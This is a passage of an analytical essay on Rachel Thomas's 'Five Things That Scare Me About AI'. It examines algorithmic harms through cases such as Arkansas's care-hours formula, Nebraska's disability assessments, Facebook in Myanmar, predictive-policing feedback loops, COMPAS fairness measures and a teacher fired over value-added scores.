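# Rachel Thomas's "Five Things That Scare Me About AI" and her account of AI's harms

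## The 2019 essay and its author

Rachel Thomas, an American mathematician and data scientist, published the essay "Five Things That Scare Me About AI" on 29 January 2019. She co-founded fast.ai, an organisation that teaches machine learning to people outside the large technology companies and elite universities. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, software finds patterns in examples supplied by programmers and applies them to new cases, instead of following rules the programmers wrote. The essay lists five ways automated systems were already hurting people, in healthcare, schools, policing and social media.

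Thomas opens the essay by citing Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, and Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company Coursera, who had both called warnings about sentient robots overblown and said that other harms were getting too little attention. She agrees and turns to those other harms. Sentient robots, which would have experiences of their own, are not quite what most people who worry about advanced AI have in mind. They tend to speak of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Neither idea requires a machine that feels anything. The essay's opening therefore doesn't address the more serious form of the worry. Thomas gave her reasons for setting superintelligence aside in other posts.

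### Career

Thomas earned a PhD in mathematics at Duke University in 2010 and then worked in the energy markets as a quant, an analyst who builds mathematical models for traders. In 2012 she was so captivated by machine learning that she moved across the country to San Francisco, as she recalled in *I was an AI researcher. Now, I am an immunology student* (2023). She was an early engineer at Uber, and in 2016 she founded fast.ai with Jeremy Howard, a data scientist and entrepreneur. In *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, Thomas (2026) writes that they were inspired by neural networks, the layered models that drive modern machine learning, and alarmed by where the major AI companies were heading. In her account, a small and homogeneous group was making decisions that affected everyone, and she and Howard hoped to broaden that group by teaching people with unlikely backgrounds.

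Thomas taught the tools she was criticising. She says that people who hear her talk about biased algorithms often assume she is against technology, and that she responds by listing her qualifications and experience.

In August 2019, a little over six months after the essay, the University of San Francisco launched a Center for Applied Data Ethics with Thomas as its director. A $750,000 gift from the philanthropic organisation of Craig Newmark, founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist, paid for the first year (University of San Francisco, 2019). In *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*, Thomas (2019) promised public seminars, research fellowships and a technology policy workshop, and reported that the university was making a data ethics course compulsory for its data science master's students. She later moved to Brisbane and became a professor of practice at Queensland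 University of Technology.

In January 2023 Thomas began a master's degree in immunology. At the time, she wrote about her fascination with the subject, citing seven online courses in a year and more than 2,000 flashcards. In August 2026 she wrote that she had burnt out from pushing against companies with vastly more money and reach. Both accounts can be true, but only the later one explains both why she left AI and why she took up immunology. She decided to return in 2025, and in August 2026 she announced that she had joined Answer.AI, the company that fast.ai had grown into, to work on AI in education.

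### Five points and five remedies

Thomas closes the essay with a remedy for each harm. Set side by side, in her order, they run as follows.

| | What scares her | One of her cases | Her remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisations bring in algorithms without ways to address mistakes | Arkansas software that wrongly cut disabled people's care | A meaningful human appeals process, and a plan made in advance for catching errors |
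| 2 | AI makes it easier not to feel responsible | A Californian gang database that included 42 babies | Take responsibility, even for a small part of a system |
| 3 | AI encodes and magnifies bias | Amazon recruiting software that penalised the word "women's" on a résumé | Look out for bias, and write datasheets for datasets |
| 4 | Optimising metrics above all else leads to bad outcomes | British heart surgeons who refused risky operations once their success rates became public | Choose not to optimise metrics alone |
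| 5 | Big technology companies have no accountability | Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar | Push for thoughtful regulation and standards |

A metric, in the fourth row, is a number people use to judge how well a system, person or organisation is doing. A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and records where the data came from, how people gathered it and what it is fit for.

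Some of Thomas's remedies are more concrete than others. An organisation can adopt an appeals process or a datasheet, and an outsider can check whether it has. "Take responsibility" is an appeal to conscience, which fits poorly with her own diagnosis that complex systems split the work into pieces so small that nobody feels answerable for the result. She borrows this point from the researcher danah boyd, who describes algorithmic systems as an extension of bureaucracy. A programmer, a vendor and a state official could each resolve to be more conscientious and still disagree about which of them has to fix an error.

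Regulation has to do more, and Thomas offers car safety as a precedent. Early cars had sharp metal dashboard knobs that lodged in people's skulls, plate glass windows, and rigid steering columns that impaled drivers. Manufacturers did not want anyone to collect safety data, and people generally blamed drivers for the problems with cars. Consumer advocates took decades to shift the discussion to design and win laws on seat belts, crash tests and the collection of crash data. The comparison works well to show that an industry can blame users for design faults and later have to stop. It is weaker on detection, because a car crash is hard to miss, while a wrongly reduced benefit may be visible only to the person living on it. This is one reason why appeals come first on her list.

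### Two premises

Thomas says early in the essay that she does not find debates about definitions very interesting, including what counts as "AI". She writes that the dynamics she describes apply to simple algorithms as well as complex ones. In practice, her subject is any algorithmic system, meaning software that makes or guides decisions, together with the people and institutions that use it. The software can be as simple as a fixed formula for allotting care hours or as complex as a neural network.

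Including ordinary software gives Thomas much more evidence, because governments were using formulas long before they used machine learning. But several of her cases therefore involve ordinary software inside a bureaucracy, and these cannot show that machine learning makes matters worse. She supports that claim with separate arguments, chiefly about bias and metrics. Because her scope is broad, her questions about appeals and responsibility still apply when the technology changes.

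Her other premise is that none of the five problems is inherent to algorithms. Near the end, she writes that technology is "just a tool" and that people can choose to use it better. She therefore doesn't oppose automation itself, and her claim puts the blame on whoever skipped the appeals process. The claim is easier to accept for missing appeals, which any agency could add, than for metrics. Later the same year, Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, wrote that most current AI approaches, at heart, optimise metrics. She and the data scientist David Uminsky expanded that post into a paper whose title calls reliance on metrics a "fundamental challenge". If the method works by pushing a number up, the danger of pushing it too far is part of the method, and people can contain that danger but can't remove it just by using the method with good intentions.

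Both premises rest on the observation that algorithms make mistakes, which Thomas traces to several sources. Code has bugs, and data can be inaccurate or biased. The people who set policy, gather data, write the software and use it can misunderstand one another, and a computer system can interact badly with the human system around it. When designers cannot measure what they care about, they have to use a proxy, such as hospital readmissions for health or arrests for crime. Even a bug-free program with accurate arrest data will mislead if arrests reflect where police patrol more than where crimes happen.

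### Why an algorithm is not a drop-in replacement for a person

Thomas often hears the objection that people make mistakes and are biased too, so one of the lectures in *11 Short Videos About AI Ethics* (2021) answers it. In the essay, she replies that organisations use algorithms differently from human judgement. She gives four differences: organisations are more likely to introduce an algorithm with no appeals process, they often use it at scale, it is cheap, and people are more likely to assume that it is objective or free of error.

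She points out that these overlap. An agency that buys software to save money will see an appeals office, or even careful checking, as an unnecessary expense. Automated systems are also used at larger scale because they are cheap. *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian government programme that unlawfully demanded welfare repayments. Officials issued about 20,000 debts a year when they did more of the work by hand, and 20,000 a week with automation.

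Software used at scale can also repeat the same error across many decisions, which is easy to miss when comparing it with biased humans. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* Thomas draws on, tells of a college student with bipolar disorder who applied for summer jobs bagging groceries. Every shop he tried used the same psychometric test and rejected him. A dozen human managers might also have been prejudiced, but probably not all in the same way, and one of them might have hired him. Uniformity can work in people's favour too, because once someone finds an error, correcting the shared software fixes every later decision at once, which no one can do for a thousand caseworkers.

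Few people dispute that algorithms operate at scale and at low cost. Thomas gives striking examples to support her claim that algorithms more often lack an appeals process, but she doesn't count how often this happens. Her claim that people presume algorithms are objective is the one psychologists have tested at length, with mixed results. In the essay, she supports it with a remark by the speaker Peter Haas, who compared AI to the ultimate authority figure in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where ordinary people followed orders to hurt others. This analogy provides little evidence about how people treat software.

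Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, summarise two conflicting findings: "algorithm aversion", reported in 2015, where people trust a computer less than its record warrants, and "algorithm appreciation", reported in 2019, where they trust it too much. Lu, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and colleagues at three Chinese universities tried to reconcile the two in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They found that people modestly prefer AI to a human, by 0.27 standard deviations, when the AI seems more capable and the task does not seem to call for personal treatment. When either condition fails, people prefer the human, by 0.50 standard deviations. In another large synthesis, covering 76,142 participants, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a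 slight average aversion of 0.21, which varies with the setting and is changing quickly.

As a statement about the general public, then, Thomas's claim is too broad. Most of her cases concern care, jobs and criminal justice, where the people affected want individual attention and tend to distrust a machine. But the trust of whoever chooses the software matters more, and in hiring that is the recruiter. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a recruiter may regard ranking résumés as impersonal work that AI does better, while applicants object to the same software because a job application is personal to them. In her talk on power, Thomas lists the mistaken belief that computers are perfectly accurate among the reasons systems go into use with no means of catching mistakes, which makes it a belief held by the organisation. The meta-analyses don't contradict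 this narrower claim, but they don't confirm it either, because they measure whether people prefer AI or a human, and an official may prefer software for its price without thinking it infallible.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are more useful to her case. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. Some had an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. In a further experiment, with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of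 the time and human ones 65%.

A conversation with a chatbot is very different from a printed notice about care hours, and Jones and colleagues found that conversation persuades far better than a bare hint, so the percentages do not apply to the systems Thomas wrote about in 2019. The finding about feedback probably does. People needed to be told the true answer before they could detect a bad adviser, and an appeals process is one of the few ways an office using an algorithm learns the true answer. Without one, staff have little reason to doubt the software, and their confidence in it makes an appeals process seem unnecessary.

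### What she added afterwards

Several ideas now associated with Thomas, most clearly surveillance, are missing from the January list or appear there only in outline. When she launched the ethics centre that August, she still named bias and the unaccountability of technology companies among the issues that alarmed her most, but she had added surveillance, disinformation and secrecy about predictive policing. Two days later she published a post on surveillance, *How IBM Helped the Nazis and What That Teaches Us About Surveillance* (2019), which made eight points. Her full argument about metrics followed in September.

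Thomas distinguished explanation from recourse later, in a talk from late 2021. She published it in May 2023, after ChatGPT and its rivals had prompted friends with no previous interest in AI ethics to ask her questions. Recourse is a way for an affected person to get a wrong decision changed. Thomas says that someone who asks why a bank refused a loan usually wants to know what would get it approved next time, and an explanation of how the software reached its decision may not help with that. She pairs recourse with contestability, which means designing a system from the start so that people can question its results, whereas designers usually add this after something has gone wrong. In the same talk, she argues that machine learning tends to centralise power. The 2019 essay's first remedy, a meaningful human appeal, already points towards recourse, but she had not yet separated recourse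 from the demand for an explanation.

Thomas has not retracted any of the five points. In her November 2025 retrospective, *A Decade of Writing Stuff That People, To My Surprise, Actually Read*, she included the essay among her most popular and influential posts and wrote that she "was (and still am) alarmed" about the harm AI does when people apply it irresponsibly to healthcare, employment decisions and policing.

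## Care hours in Arkansas and hate speech in Myanmar: errors nobody answered for

Thomas uses the case of ARChoices twice, first as an example of a system with no effective way to appeal and then as an example of nobody taking responsibility. ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays for aides to help disabled and elderly people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. It is funded through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the states run under federal rules.

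### How the formula set people's hours

For about seventeen years, state nurses assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' judgment with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. Kemp (2017), the state's chief justice, described how it worked in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A nurse still asked 286 questions, but software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers. The department had set a fixed number of weekly hours for each tier, from 6 to 81. The nurse could not move anyone to a different tier, whatever their needs.

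Lecher (2018) reported in The Verge article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that only about 60 of the answers counted. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who fought the cuts, kept a list of absurdities, including an assessor's record that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

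Thomas describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. Thomas writes that Dobbs lost 20 hours of help a week, but in Lecher's account her hours fell from 56 to 32, a loss of 24. Thomas also writes, not quite accurately, that people had no way to appeal. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients arguing about procedure. That record supports Thomas's call for a *meaningful* appeals process better than her description does, because the process Arkansas had was not meaningful.

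De Liban's own account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, puts the number of people whose care was cut at about 4,000 of the 8,000 on the programme. According to the plaintiffs' court filings, by May 2016 the formula had lowered hours for 47% of beneficiaries and raised them for 43%. Thomas leaves out the people who gained, though the change redistributed care on a large scale as well as cutting it. The roughly even split is little reassurance, because the plaintiffs argued that the cuts fell hardest on the most severely disabled, and described missed meals and soiled clothes in sworn statements.

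### What the lawsuits uncovered and what the judges decided

The software errors came out almost by accident, in a federal lawsuit De Liban had filed in 2016. He was questioning Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who heads interRAI, the non-profit research network behind the formula. De Liban asked whether Fries could sort one client's assessment into a category himself, and Fries worked through the answers of an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the department had been using the wrong calculation.

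The software vendor, the Center for Information Management, had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The vendor's president told Lecher that the cerebral palsy problem was "an error on our part". Fries reported to the state that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, but he denied that it was an error and called the choice between versions very marginal. New York uses the version without diabetes.

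The courts ruled on whether the department had given proper notice, not on any of this. In the autumn of 2016 a federal judge ruled that the department's notices did not properly explain why it was cutting people's hours. The state courts then considered how the department had adopted the formula. Its formal notice of the new rule mentioned a pay rise for carers and the merger of two older programmes, but not the formula. A letter in December 2015 told beneficiaries that they would "continue to receive the same services". In November 2017 Kemp and the other justices upheld a temporary order protecting seven plaintiffs, because the department had probably broken the state's rules on notice.

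In May 2018 the trial court barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the formula on anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the department. The department brought in an emergency rule, and the trial judge held the department in contempt. The state supreme court overturned the contempt finding, though the chief justice wrote in dissent that the department appeared to have circumvented the order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Once the department had properly adopted a new rule, the trial court lifted its ban and the supreme court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

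The litigation exposed the bugs, but the rulings were about whether people had been properly told of the formula. Under those rulings, a formula full of mistakes could have been lawful and a perfect one unlawful, depending on the notice given. Thomas's account, in which a lengthy court case uncovered the errors and people got their hours back, misses this distinction. It also simplifies what happened to Dobbs, who got her hours back after the federal ruling, lost them again when the department rewrote its notices, and regained them during her appeal, around the time the cerebral palsy error came to light. When Lecher wrote, she was expecting another cut.

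### The case for a formula

Arkansas officials argued that relying on nurses' discretion invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, although beneficiaries replied that nobody had produced evidence of this. The federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, and during the litigation a federal official wrote that the government would not approve a return to nurses' discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The new programme also allowed the state to clear a waiting list of 554 people.

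Fries argued in his defence that money is limited and a formula based on studies shares it out more sensibly. He conceded that most people could not understand the formula, but didn't think this mattered, and compared it to his washing machine. He also told Lecher that he advises states to let existing beneficiaries keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and to give staff some room to change the results. He said Arkansas ignored this advice and called what it did "really stupid".

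These are decent arguments for having a formula, but they don't explain why nobody at the department checked whether the software was running the right one. They also leave out the budget. The formula only sets proportions, such as one tier getting twice the care of another. The department decides how many hours each tier gets. If it had given every tier more hours, the same software would have cut far fewer people's hours.

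### Who was responsible

danah boyd, the researcher Thomas cites on this point, observes that bureaucracy "has often been used to shift or evade responsibility", and gives the extreme example of senior Nazi officials who did not see themselves as responsible for the Holocaust. On boyd's account, algorithms give an organisation more places to put the blame. The Arkansas nurses did just that. De Liban recalls them saying: "It's not me; it's the computer."

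Thomas's main example is Fries. When Lecher asked Fries whether his group should find a way to explain the formula to people, Fries said it probably should, and that he should probably also dust under his bed. He later clarified that he thought the job belonged to whoever put the system into use. Thomas calls this callous, and it is hard to read it otherwise. Her talk from late 2021 is less fair to him. In it she says that he earns royalties through a private company and blamed policymakers for the errors. But Lecher describes interRAI as a non-profit that charges vendors a small royalty, and the decision Fries called stupid was the abrupt switch, which the state did make.

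An internal department email chain is better evidence of evasion. After learning of the cerebral palsy error, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had waived their right to fight the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department hadn't found. One official eventually wrote that compensating people "feels like the right thing to do" and would put the department on the right side of the story.

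By the end, though, it was fairly clear who had done what. The vendor miscoded a disease, and the state set the hours, skipped the checks and wrote the misleading letter. But nobody had a duty to look for errors until a lawyer, after hundreds of hours of work, made them. Thomas's advice to take responsibility even for a small part of a system would have changed little here unless somebody's part had included testing the results.

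### The same failure with new software

In January 2019 Arkansas replaced the formula with another assessment, in which nurses from the company Optum ask the questions and an algorithm sorts people into tiers. The old system had mostly cut people's hours, but the new one removed people from the programme altogether. The lawyers say 30% of those on the programme were found ineligible. According to state figures in Arkansas Business, 17% of 2,431 current beneficiaries were denied, and reviews later found nearly 150 people eligible after all. If all of them were among the roughly 410 current beneficiaries denied, more than a third of those denials were wrong.

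Three beneficiaries appealed at once and asked to keep their care while they waited, as Medicaid rules entitled them to do. The department cut them off anyway, which it later said was a mistake, and they went without the care for two or three months. In December 2022 a federal appeals court allowed them to pursue state officials personally for damages, without deciding whether they were right (*Elder v. Gillespie*, Smith 2022). The ruling partly answers boyd's question about whom to hold responsible in a complex system, because it shows that a court can hold individual officials responsible if the right they ignored was clear enough.

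The officials settled in 2023 for $460,000, which covered compensation and legal costs. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* also lists changes for all of the roughly 11,000 people then enrolled, including staff training, new notices and more time to appeal while keeping their benefits. Legal Aid says it warned the department at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 about cutting off benefits during appeals.

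A similar dispute is now under way in Nebraska, which in July 2025 began using an interRAI assessment to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. Each person gets a score, with 1.0 meaning average need, and each range of scores corresponds to a funding tier. According to Nebraska DHHS's *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026), 53% of 4,570 people stayed in the same tier, 24% moved up and 17% moved down. The department concludes that these results are not materially different from those of the old assessment, under which about 10% of renewals led to a lower tier. But it used to reassess people only when their care team asked, and now it reassesses everyone yearly. By its figures, 785 people moved down in eleven months under the new system, compared with about 260 a year under the old one.

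One of those who lost money is Nicholas Bessey, whose guardian is suing the state. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) describes a cut in his yearly budget from about $194,000 to $126,000. The notice gave no dollar amount and stated that his level "has not changed". At his hearing, his side pointed out wrong answers in the assessment, including ones about his medications and health conditions. The department upheld the cut because he had not shown that correcting them would change his funding. His lawyers say the state has never published the rules that turn answers into tiers, so he probably could not have shown this. These are one side's claims, and the suit began only this year.

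Families had filed 238 appeals by the end of January 2026, and the state had not reversed a single decision, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. The department says some of the 46 appeals withdrawn or dismissed were cases it had already reviewed and adjusted, so the lack of reversals makes appealing look slightly more hopeless than it is. One father found 49 mistakes and other problems in his son's assessment. The department corrected several answers, but the son's score stayed 0.01 short of the higher tier.

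In September 2026 two parents who are mental health professionals told a state committee that officials had made typing errors when copying the scoring table. They estimated that such errors could shift nearly $68,000 from someone who needs it to someone who doesn't (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*). The department promised to look into the claim. It is taking bids for an outside review, with results expected in spring 2027. It refuses to pause the cuts in the meantime because it would still have to pay for the increases. In October a disability alliance asked the governor to replace two senior health officials (Reyes, 2026, *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations*).

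In April 2026, Nebraska passed a law requiring a supervisor to review any assessment that lowers someone's tier, a step Arkansas did not take. A supervisor can catch a wrong answer about medication, but would catch a typing error in the scoring table only by checking the table itself.

### From explanation to recourse

In her later talk, Thomas returned to Dobbs and argued that Dobbs needed someone to change the decision more than she needed an explanation. Thomas gives a clearer example from France, where a woman lost benefits because of a software bug. Her case manager agreed that it was a bug but had no power to restore the benefits.

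Thomas takes the term "actionable recourse" from the computer scientist Berk Ustun, and here she blends his idea with another, the correction of a system's mistakes. Ustun studies how people could change their own circumstances to get a different result, for example by paying off a credit card before applying for a loan. Dobbs could not change her cerebral palsy, and the formula was supposed to respond to it. She needed the department to correct its own mistake. A system could offer excellent recourse in Ustun's sense and still have no way to correct its mistakes.

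She may also underrate explanation. It is not enough, as Thomas says, but an appeal can do little without it. The Arkansas bug was discovered when an expert traced one woman's answers through the formula, and Bessey's lawyers say he is losing because nobody will do the same for him. When Idaho brought in its own care formula, it called the mathematics a trade secret, and a lawyer for the beneficiaries told Lecher that the officials hearing appeals said it was beyond their expertise to question the result.

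A successful appeal fixes only one case. Tech Policy Press objects to individual hearings because they leave the algorithm unchanged, so the next person has to appeal over the same problem. Contestability, Thomas's other addition, has more to offer here. In Arkansas, building it in from the start could have meant letting nurses flag results that looked wrong and requiring someone to investigate when many flags involved the same diagnosis. That person would then have seen a pattern in the hundreds of wrong results for people with cerebral palsy.

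Thomas uses Robodebt, an Australian welfare programme, as her example of what happens at scale without these safeguards. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost their job and claimed welfare, appeared to have an undeclared income of A$1,000 a fortnight. They had to prove otherwise, often with documents they no longer had. Thomas slightly overstates the scale when she speaks of 20,000 debts a week, because reports at the time gave that figure for letters querying people's income, and not every letter led to a debt. Unlike the Arkansas software, Robodebt's did what its designers intended. The mistake was the averaging itself, so a search for bugs would not have found it.

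### What the law gives people

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision or to appeal one. Medicaid is an exception. A state must give at least ten days' notice before cutting someone's benefits, and if the person appeals in time, it must continue the benefits until the hearing is over, as Smith sets out. The constitutional rule behind this dates from 1970, long before Arkansas broke it. Credit law also requires lenders to give their reasons for refusing a loan, so the applicant in Thomas's loan example would learn why, but the bank wouldn't have to reconsider.

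The European Union goes further. Since May 2018 its General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that seriously affect a person and are made by software alone. Where it allows them, it generally entitles people to human review, a chance to contest the result, and meaningful information about the logic involved. The newer AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including some used to decide on public benefits. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

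### Facebook in Myanmar and in Germany

Thomas's case against the technology companies is much larger in scale and doesn't involve a software bug. In 2013, 2014 and 2015, people warned Facebook executives that users in Myanmar were spreading hatred of an ethnic minority, the Rohingya, and inciting violence against them. At the start of 2015 Facebook had two contractors who spoke Burmese, and it hired two more that year. The army's campaign of killing and expulsion in 2017 drove some 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

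In the essay, Thomas writes that the UN "ruled" in early 2018 that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the genocide. Those words came from Marzuki Darusman, chair of a UN fact-finding mission, who was speaking to reporters that March, not issuing a ruling. He was describing social media, and added that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. The mission was more careful in its report that August, where it called Facebook's response slow and ineffective but said that how far posts had led to real violence still needed independent study. Thomas later changed "ruled" to "found", which is closer but still firmer than the report.

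Facebook acknowledged in November 2018 that it had not done enough. Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that the company's algorithms had actively promoted the hatred, a more serious charge than failing to remove it. Rohingya refugees sued the company, by then called Meta, in California in December 2021 for $150 billion. The Gambia's genocide case at the International Court of Justice is against Myanmar as a state, so the court cannot order Meta to pay anything in that case.

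Thomas contrasts Facebook's response in Myanmar with its response in Germany, where a 2017 law threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal posts. Facebook hired 1,200 moderators in Germany in under a year, but only "dozens" in Myanmar five years after the first warnings. She infers that Facebook may respond only to a credible threat of a large fine.

The timing supports her. Facebook hired the German moderators before it had paid anything under the law, and its first fine, in 2019, was only €2 million, so the threat of fines seems to have prompted the hiring. But Germany was also a rich advertising market where the company had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and the law set deadlines as short as 24 hours, which nobody can meet without a lot of staff. Because the two countries differ in so many ways, comparing them can't isolate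 the effect of the fine. Facebook also sometimes acted without one, as when it removed the accounts of Myanmar's army chief on the day the UN mission published its report. Bad publicity evidently influenced the company too, though its effect was late and much smaller.

The German example also contradicts Thomas's claim that big technology companies have "zero accountability", since they had some in places where a government could and would impose it. Her remedy is harder to apply to Myanmar than she allows, because the army there was behind much of the hatred. A Burmese law with €50 million fines would have given the power to fine companies to a state whose soldiers were attacking the people the law was meant to protect.

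## Policing, teacher scores and YouTube: bias and over-used metrics

The Arkansas software went wrong partly because of bugs. Thomas's third and fourth points, about bias and metrics, mostly concern software that works as designed but relies on a misleading proxy. For example, a police force has to use the crimes its officers found or residents reported to judge where crime happens.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

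Thomas says that whenever she gives a talk on bias, someone asks whether algorithms just reflect how the world is. She answers that they also change it through feedback loops, where a system's output changes the data it later learns from. If policing software sends more police to a neighbourhood, this can lead to more arrests there, and the software may then send still more police.

Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but the records happen to show 11 past crimes in one and 10 in the other. Every day the software sends all patrols to the area with more recorded crimes, where they log 10 more. After ten days the records show 111 crimes in the first area and still only 10 in the second, because no officer was there to log the crimes that took place.

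*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the paper Thomas cites, uses a gentler rule. Each day one officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to their records, so an area with 60% of the records has a 60% chance of a visit. If both areas have equal crime, the split of visits settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If the areas start with 11 and 10 records, the first could end up with anything from about a third to nearly three quarters of the visits, and collecting more data would not correct this.

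The result is more extreme when the two areas have different crime rates. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If both areas start with equal records, the second produces about 52% of new records, so it gets more visits, which produce more records, and nothing corrects the imbalance. The software correctly identifies the area with more crime, but it sends all the police there when a fair share would be just over half.

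Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on drug crime in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from public health data. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about one and a half times as high in the first. Assigning patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 61% of them to the first area, but the model sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

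They propose a simple repair, which is to throw away discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the software ignores 90% of the crimes police discover there. In simulations this brought the split close to the true one. But the repair assumes that police and residents record crime in proportion to how much occurs, and the paper acknowledges considerable evidence that they don't. Thomas writes only that more police "can" lead to more arrests. The simulations support that, but they do not measure how far any real police force has drifted from the true split.

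### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

Thomas's next example of bias is software "used to decide prison sentences" that had twice as high a false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones. The software, Northpointe's COMPAS, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

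Thomas has the ratio right, but Broward used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Other courts use COMPAS in sentencing. Wisconsin's highest court allowed this as long as judges also receive written cautions, including that the company keeps the weighting secret and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders (*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reproduces the ruling).

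Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because its warnings were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. ProPublica itself found that 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants COMPAS flagged were later arrested.

Both sides can be right, because a score can give the same results for two groups on some measures and very different results on another. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, and 50 reoffend in the first and 30 in the second. The score catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, which is 30 people in the first and 18 in the second. In each group 60% of its flags are correct, so it flags 50 people in the first and 30 in the second, and 20 and 12 of those flags are wrong. The score therefore wrongly flags 40% of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend, and 17% of the 70 in the second.

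Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is unavoidable. If p is the share of a group that reoffends and v is the share of flags that are correct, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of reoffenders caught.

When p differs between groups and v does not, either the false positive rate or the share of reoffenders caught has to differ too. In Broward, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the white rate, while keeping the flags equally reliable, would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova suggests that it is sometimes better to give up equal reliability, for instance by setting a different cutoff for each group. Nearly a decade later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that the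 two sides of the dispute were measuring different things.

We can't use the algebra to decide which measure should take priority. A judge deciding whom to release wants to know how often a high score is right. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of getting a high score anyway. ProPublica defended its analysis from the defendant's point of view.

Everyone in this dispute uses arrests as a proxy for reoffending, but American police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes, so many people who reoffend never appear in the data. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the gap between 51% and 39% may be due to policing rather than reoffending. Separately, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%.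 The error hardly affected the false positive rates, so it does not undermine Thomas's figure.

COMPAS therefore supports her claim that algorithms can put a heavier burden on one group. It is weaker evidence that they *magnify* bias, because showing that requires a comparison with what judges would have done without the score. Chouldechova points to a large literature in which statistical tools are more accurate than professional judgment. The Amazon recruiting software that marked down the word "women's" is a clearer example of encoded bias, since it is hard to think of a measure of fairness that it would satisfy.

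### How Sarah Wysocki lost her job

Thomas writes that an opaque algorithm fired Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, two months after her assistant principal praised her lessons. The city's evaluation scheme, called IMPACT, gave her a low "value-added" score, which estimates how much a teacher contributed by comparing pupils' test results with those predicted from their earlier results.

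Wysocki suspected that her pupils' earlier test results were false. *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) reports that more than half of them came from a school under investigation for an unusual number of erasures on its tests, and that Wysocki said some who had scored "advanced" arrived unable to read. If a class's true level was 60 but its altered tests showed 75, a teacher who brought the class to 70 would have raised it by 10 points, but the record would show a loss of 5. Thomas describes this as Wysocki's suspicion, and the investigation had not finished when Wysocki lost her job.

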